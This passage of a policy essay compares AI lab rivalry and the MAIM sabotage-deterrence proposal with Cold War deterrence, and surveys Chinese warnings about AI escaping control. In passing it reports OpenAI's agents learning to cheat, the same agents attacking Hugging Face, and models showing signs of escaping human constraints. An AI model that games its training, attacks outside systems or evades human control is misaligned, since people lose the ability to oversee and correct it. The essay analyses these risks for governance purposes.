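There may well be a good reason for the redaction. If the evidence described how Anthropic uses AI to do research faster, publishing it would have shown every competitor how to do the same. But a company also profits from keeping such methods secret, and an outsider can't tell from a redacted paragraph whether the motive was caution or commercial advantage. Competitors may also assume something worse than the truth, as American analysts did when they could not find the Soviet missile sites. If competitors think Anthropic is further ahead than it is, they have more reason to hurry.

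OpenAI chose differently later that month. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the company's figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collected reactions to the post, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent scores for Anthropic's models. If so, a rival's disclosure led Anthropic to publish in December something it had withheld in November. The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended this approach to the Cold War in 1962, with one side making a small concession without waiting for a treaty and inviting the other to match it.

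Loss curves are good for companies to exchange because they show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. Satellite photographs similarly let Americans count Soviet missiles without teaching anyone to build one. But even a loss curve alone can be alarming. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply up to GPT-6.2, with a further drop for a model the company has not released. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a competitor slightly behind might cut corners after seeing such a curve.

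An intermediary could reduce the conflict by examining the secret evidence and publishing only a conclusion. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. Its policy already calls for outside review whenever it makes heavy cuts to a risk report on a highly capable model. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must have no financial interest in the company, and their comments are public. METR has now worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is better placed than either company to inform one about the other. The Soviet Union and the United States had no inspector with that much access to both sides during the missile gap years.

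### Rivals who live under the same law

The objection that signals get misread between unfamiliar cultures has little force for AI companies, which can notice, identify and understand one another's signals far more easily than Washington and Hanoi could. They share a language and a technical vocabulary, can buy and test each other's released models, and hire each other's staff. Amodei ran research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

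It is harder for companies to believe each other's offers. A company could propose a limit to freeze its lead if it is ahead, or to catch up if it is behind. Altman and Brockman's proposal is consistent with either motive and also with sincere alarm. Kaplan's criticism of it is just as hard to interpret, since any company will find fault with a measure that makes it look bad. Familiarity does not remove these doubts. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI and left after disagreements with its leaders. Sharing the danger does not remove the doubts either, because two companies can both fear a catastrophe and still disagree about how close it is.

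Unlike the Cold War governments, the companies answer to a legal authority. Khrushchev could claim missiles he didn't have without answering to anyone, but an American company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. A statement in a filing for a share sale therefore deserves more belief than the same words in a speech. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. OpenAI has also had to adapt its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice.

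Investors also discourage companies from slowing down, because they put up money for growth. A company that paused alone could lose its customers and many of its researchers to a competitor within months. The American and Soviet governments did not have to worry that their weapons designers would change sides for a better offer, so in this respect companies may find restraint harder than governments did.

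A regulator could do more than goodwill to change the incentive to accelerate. In the RAND example where each side gained 24 by accelerating, a fine of 30 for doing so would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither side would need to trust the other. Government backing may also be necessary because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown could look like one.

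Washington has not made the accord mandatory. A penalty is also useful only if someone can detect the violation, which again raises the problem of what to measure. Still, the self-made-enemy objection and the doubts about sincerity are considerably weaker between two American companies than between Washington and Moscow, because a third party can inspect both companies and could be given the power to punish either.

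These criticisms still apply fully between developers in different countries. All six companies with an audit deadline are American. Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible common regime would no longer have to treat each other as threats to steal their models, but that their security should still be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers outside it. A Chinese developer outside the regime would still pose a threat of theft, and no American court could fine it for crossing the limit.

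## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

No court can enforce limits on both American and Chinese AI developers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments instead to deter each other's most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other and survive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

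Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In their illustration, a developer builds an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and makes 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of advances would take a year. The state that owned the resulting AI might be able to disarm every rival, or it might lose control of the AI. They treat both outcomes as threats to other states' survival, so a rival has grounds to attack whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

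In Tan's model of a race, a state that waits can do nothing about its rival's deployment. MAIM gives it something to do.

### A ladder from spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, a term strategists use for steps of increasing violence.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
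| Overt sabotage | Openly hacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain to each other in advance how they would escalate from minor sabotage to more severe attacks, so that nobody mistakes a hack for the start of a war. Large data centres would be built far from cities and left unfortified, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbots. Controls on chips would keep the technology away from terrorists and reckless governments, because the threat of sabotage deters only those who weigh consequences.

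MAIM is only loosely comparable to MAD. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, using weapons that survived it, whereas under MAIM it attacks before the rival has finished building. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics who look for a secure second strike in MAIM are applying the wrong test. But a secure second strike made it safe for a state to wait rather than attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay in the open, but Wohlstetter worried about bombers in the open because they tempted the enemy to attack in a crisis.

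### Where is the line?

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. For nuclear powers, a missile launch is an obvious trigger because it is hard to mistake for anything else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent. A rival could approach superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

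Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as the line that would trigger sabotage. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this is almost the last moment when anyone could react. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.) An earlier line is hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and its developers can't predict by how much.

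Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by causing a national blackout. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act reasonably. But the gradual automation of research is harder to recognize than a national blackout, which is unmistakable even if nobody fixed the threshold beforehand. When asked in a Lawfare interview whether superhuman skill at hacking or at creating biological weapons would trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

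Events in 2026 support Abecassis's view. METR had seen Anthropic's internal data, yet the two disagreed about how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would find it far harder to decide when such research has crossed a line.

### Software that no satellite can photograph

American satellites could correct the missile estimates of 1961 because an intercontinental missile needs a large launch site, but a better way to train an AI model may fit in a few pages of code. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that foreign observers can track chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had built with much less money and equipment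 than comparable American ones.

Observers could therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. If a Chinese laboratory found a much better design, Washington might not notice. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may learn how to catch up. Under MAIM, a state that fears sabotage has a reason to understate its progress, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to deter an attack.

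Physical evidence will also become less informative over time, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could delay advanced AI but not stop it permanently. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve the requirement every year. After five years it needs about 3,100. Satellites would probably spot a project with 100,000 chips, but one with 3,100 might fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

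Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments knew about MAIM. They also say that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and disrupt it. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat requires a line that can be monitored, and monitoring it requires inspections that states would accept only if the threat had already succeeded. He would rather restrict chip manufacture or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Those restrictions would stop advanced AI much earlier and delay some of its benefits, and the efficiency improvements that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe could still undermine them.

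During the missile gap controversy, analysts filled such holes in the evidence with assumptions about what the enemy wanted. MAIM makes this habit more dangerous, because a government may now decide whether to attack based on the analysts' estimate. Suppose a government puts the loss from a rival's superintelligence at 1,000 and the harm from a strike and its consequences at 50, and expects the strike to work. It gains on average by striking whenever it thinks the chance that the rival is close exceeds 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. If it struck every time its estimate reached 6 per cent, and its estimates were accurate, 94 of every 100 strikes would hit a project that was not close.

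Arnold's AI Frontiers essay describes how this reasoning could spiral, with each side attacking early because it expects the other to. The defenders' reply is partly right, since a frightened government might reason this way without any doctrine. But Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that sabotage will become more accepted and that governments will prepare the means for it, which would make it easier to act on a 6 per cent suspicion.

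### Would sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and chip supply chains are fragile. A developer that tried to fix all this would fall behind its competitors.

Abecassis doubts that disruption would be enough. Developers monitor training closely, and if someone corrupts a model they can restore an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games he has watched, which he notes are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them down, but never halted one.

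Suppose that a project needs 24 months of work and that a saboteur destroys two months' progress every six months. The project still finishes, but in 34 months. If two rival countries' projects both lose progress at this rate, both finish ten months late and in the same order.

The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had raised a related problem in 2025. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it may have little to lose by trying. Ellsberg's "critical risk", which he used to explain why threats failed against Hanoi, makes this precise. If success is worth 100, giving up is worth 0 and a sabotaged attempt is worth −*L*, then trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of sabotage is below 100/(100 + *L*).

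| Extra loss from a sabotaged attempt (*L*) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |

If the prize is as large as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, threatening to destroy data centres would deter a project only if the sabotage were almost certain to work. The alternative is to increase *L* by threatening things other than AI, as the top of their escalation ladder does. Abecassis warns that this would turn a threat to make the project fail into a threat to punish the country, and that threats of punishment are generally more likely to lead to escalation. He adds that leaders often dislike gambling even at favourable odds, so a lower chance of successful sabotage might deter them in practice.

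Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because repeated interference would push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. This seems plausible, but the aim is much more modest than preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Governments currently regard training a large model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would work only if governments started to see the training run as the provocation. A Chinese threat would also have to remain credible if the United States threatened to retaliate. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.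 Washington, knowing this, might dismiss the threat as a bluff.

Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect threats of sabotage to become less credible as AI improves computer security. If hacking stopped working, a government would have only missiles left and might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its best model there.

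Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms will change once officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are already routine for intelligence agencies. Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute the RAND critics' description of the threat as coercive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and the saboteur as defending itself.

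The objection to assuming a calculating opponent is strongest against this proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like MAD, requires rational actors, but they also describe Cold War officials who thought defeat by an enemy worse than risking nuclear war, and they expect similar thinking in an AI race. Those officials may have been rational but placed a very high value on not losing. According to the table above, only a very high chance of sabotage would stop people with that priority. Private companies also do most AI development, so a government may let a project continue for fear of harming its own side's best chance in the race.

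Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication fails, early attacks can act as a message that the rival has gone too far. American officials thought much the same about bombing North Vietnam. Hanoi knew who was bombing it, but a victim of covert sabotage may not even know that it was attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training is unpredictable enough to hide an attack. A victim that blames a software bug won't learn that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning the victim's ability to identify the attacker. An attack can do damage without attribution, but it works as a warning only if the victim recognizes it as one.

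### What does a state get for holding back?

Schelling observed that a threat implies a promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. Hendrycks and colleagues offer something like this promise. Inspections would protect ordinary AI services from attack, and they intend the standoff to last only until states can develop AI under better verification.

But a state that held back would struggle to tell whether its rival was keeping the promise. Chips fail and training runs go wrong even without sabotage. Once each side knows the other has weapons designed to imitate such failures, a state may mistake a faulty cooling system for a breach of the agreement. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended when officers compared independent sensors, and a developer would need an equally good way to distinguish a bug from an attack.

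Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the proposal, would conclude that a rival is belligerent if it hardens its data centres and refuses inspection despite repeated warnings. But a peaceful state whose data centres were repeatedly hacked would harden them too, and might well distrust inspectors. The attacks could therefore produce the behaviour that seems to justify further attacks, which is close to the old objection about self-made enemies.

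Some of the RAND critics now recommend such protection. In an early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and hardens its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) also recommends resilience, inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

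Wohlstetter gave much the same advice about bombers. The weakness of Mazarr's plan is that it relies on gradual AI progress. If recursive AI development could give one side a decisive lead within months, a pledge not to interfere would be very hard to keep. And if Washington followed Mazarr while Beijing followed Hendrycks, American precautions would look to Beijing like preparations for a bid to dominate.

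### An accident the rival does not want either

Cold War deterrence aimed to prevent something a Soviet government might decide to do, but half of MAIM's justification is the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, which no government would choose. A threat can reduce that danger only by discouraging the haste that makes an accident more likely, and the developer already has an excellent reason to avoid one. A developer that continues anyway probably thinks the risk is small, so evidence that the risk is large might do more good than a threat, and would cost much less.

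Treating success and failure as equal grounds for attack also makes reassurance harder. If an American company proved to Chinese inspectors that it could control its most powerful system, China would have less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear American domination. Better safety research would therefore change the reason for an attack without removing it. To be safe from sabotage, the United States would have to show either that it was not building such a system or that China would share in it.

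Sabotage could even cause the accident. The ladder includes poisoning a model's training data and corrupting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI's agents learned to cheat from faults that nobody had planted, so a saboteur can't be sure that damage will only make a model less capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states in a long standoff would train AI to work against powerful adversaries, which would encourage it to seek power. They don't claim to know whether this effect would outweigh the benefit of giving researchers more time to make AI safe.

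A rival may not recognize an accident as one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace, which raises the risk of escalation. Just as the bomber crash at Thule could have looked like a Soviet attack, a runaway American AI that broke into Chinese computers might look like the start of an American sabotage campaign.

### Warnings from Beijing

Each government might believe the other's offers more if it knew that both feared losing control of AI. The Chinese government has expressed this fear more and more openly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, called for constant improvement in measures to prevent loss of control. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers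 had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

The bluntest warning came on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival, and that no country could deal with such risks alone. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), so the wording was evidently deliberate. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential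 risk in such an authoritative outlet.

These are only statements, and they serve other purposes. The same essay blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for treating AI as a security weapon. A country that is behind in chips would gain if its rival slowed down, whether or not it was frightened. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a commentary on the Qiushi website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), took the danger of losing control seriously and then cited the attack as proof that American policy leaves too much to the market. A writer can sincerely fear an accident and expect it to happen in someone else's laboratory. In Tan's model, a state that thinks only its rival is careless has more reason to hurry.

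There are better reasons to believe the warnings than their wording. Chinese officials read Qiushi for guidance, so a warning there is harder to disown than a remark to foreign diplomats. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in talks between Chinese and American experts reports that many on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. Such concerns are harder to fake through years of technical discussion than in an editorial.

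Chinese companies' actions suggest the opposite. The jacquesthibs post reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers AI that improves itself a very plain idea. American developers have similar ambitions, so companies in both countries are openly working towards what Hendrycks calls a red line. The Qiushi essay calls for red lines but does not specify any or ask anyone to slow down.

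On 19 November Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, so it is unclear whether the two governments think they agreed to the same thing.

A shared fear of accidents probably makes some signals easier to believe. If China proposes that each government tell the other promptly when an AI system escapes, the United States can believe the offer without trusting China very much, because China would benefit too. The fear does much less to make a promise not to build superintelligence believable, since a government might break that promise if it became confident that it could control one. The fear could also make a threat of sabotage harder to interpret, because a state that wanted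 to stop a successful rival could say it was preventing an accident.

The Qiushi essay recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on flood forecasts might improve relations, but neither government would learn much from it about what the other's most advanced laboratories are doing. A prompt and accurate report of an accident in one of those laboratories would be far more convincing, because it would embarrass the government that sent it and might reveal how capable its systems had become.
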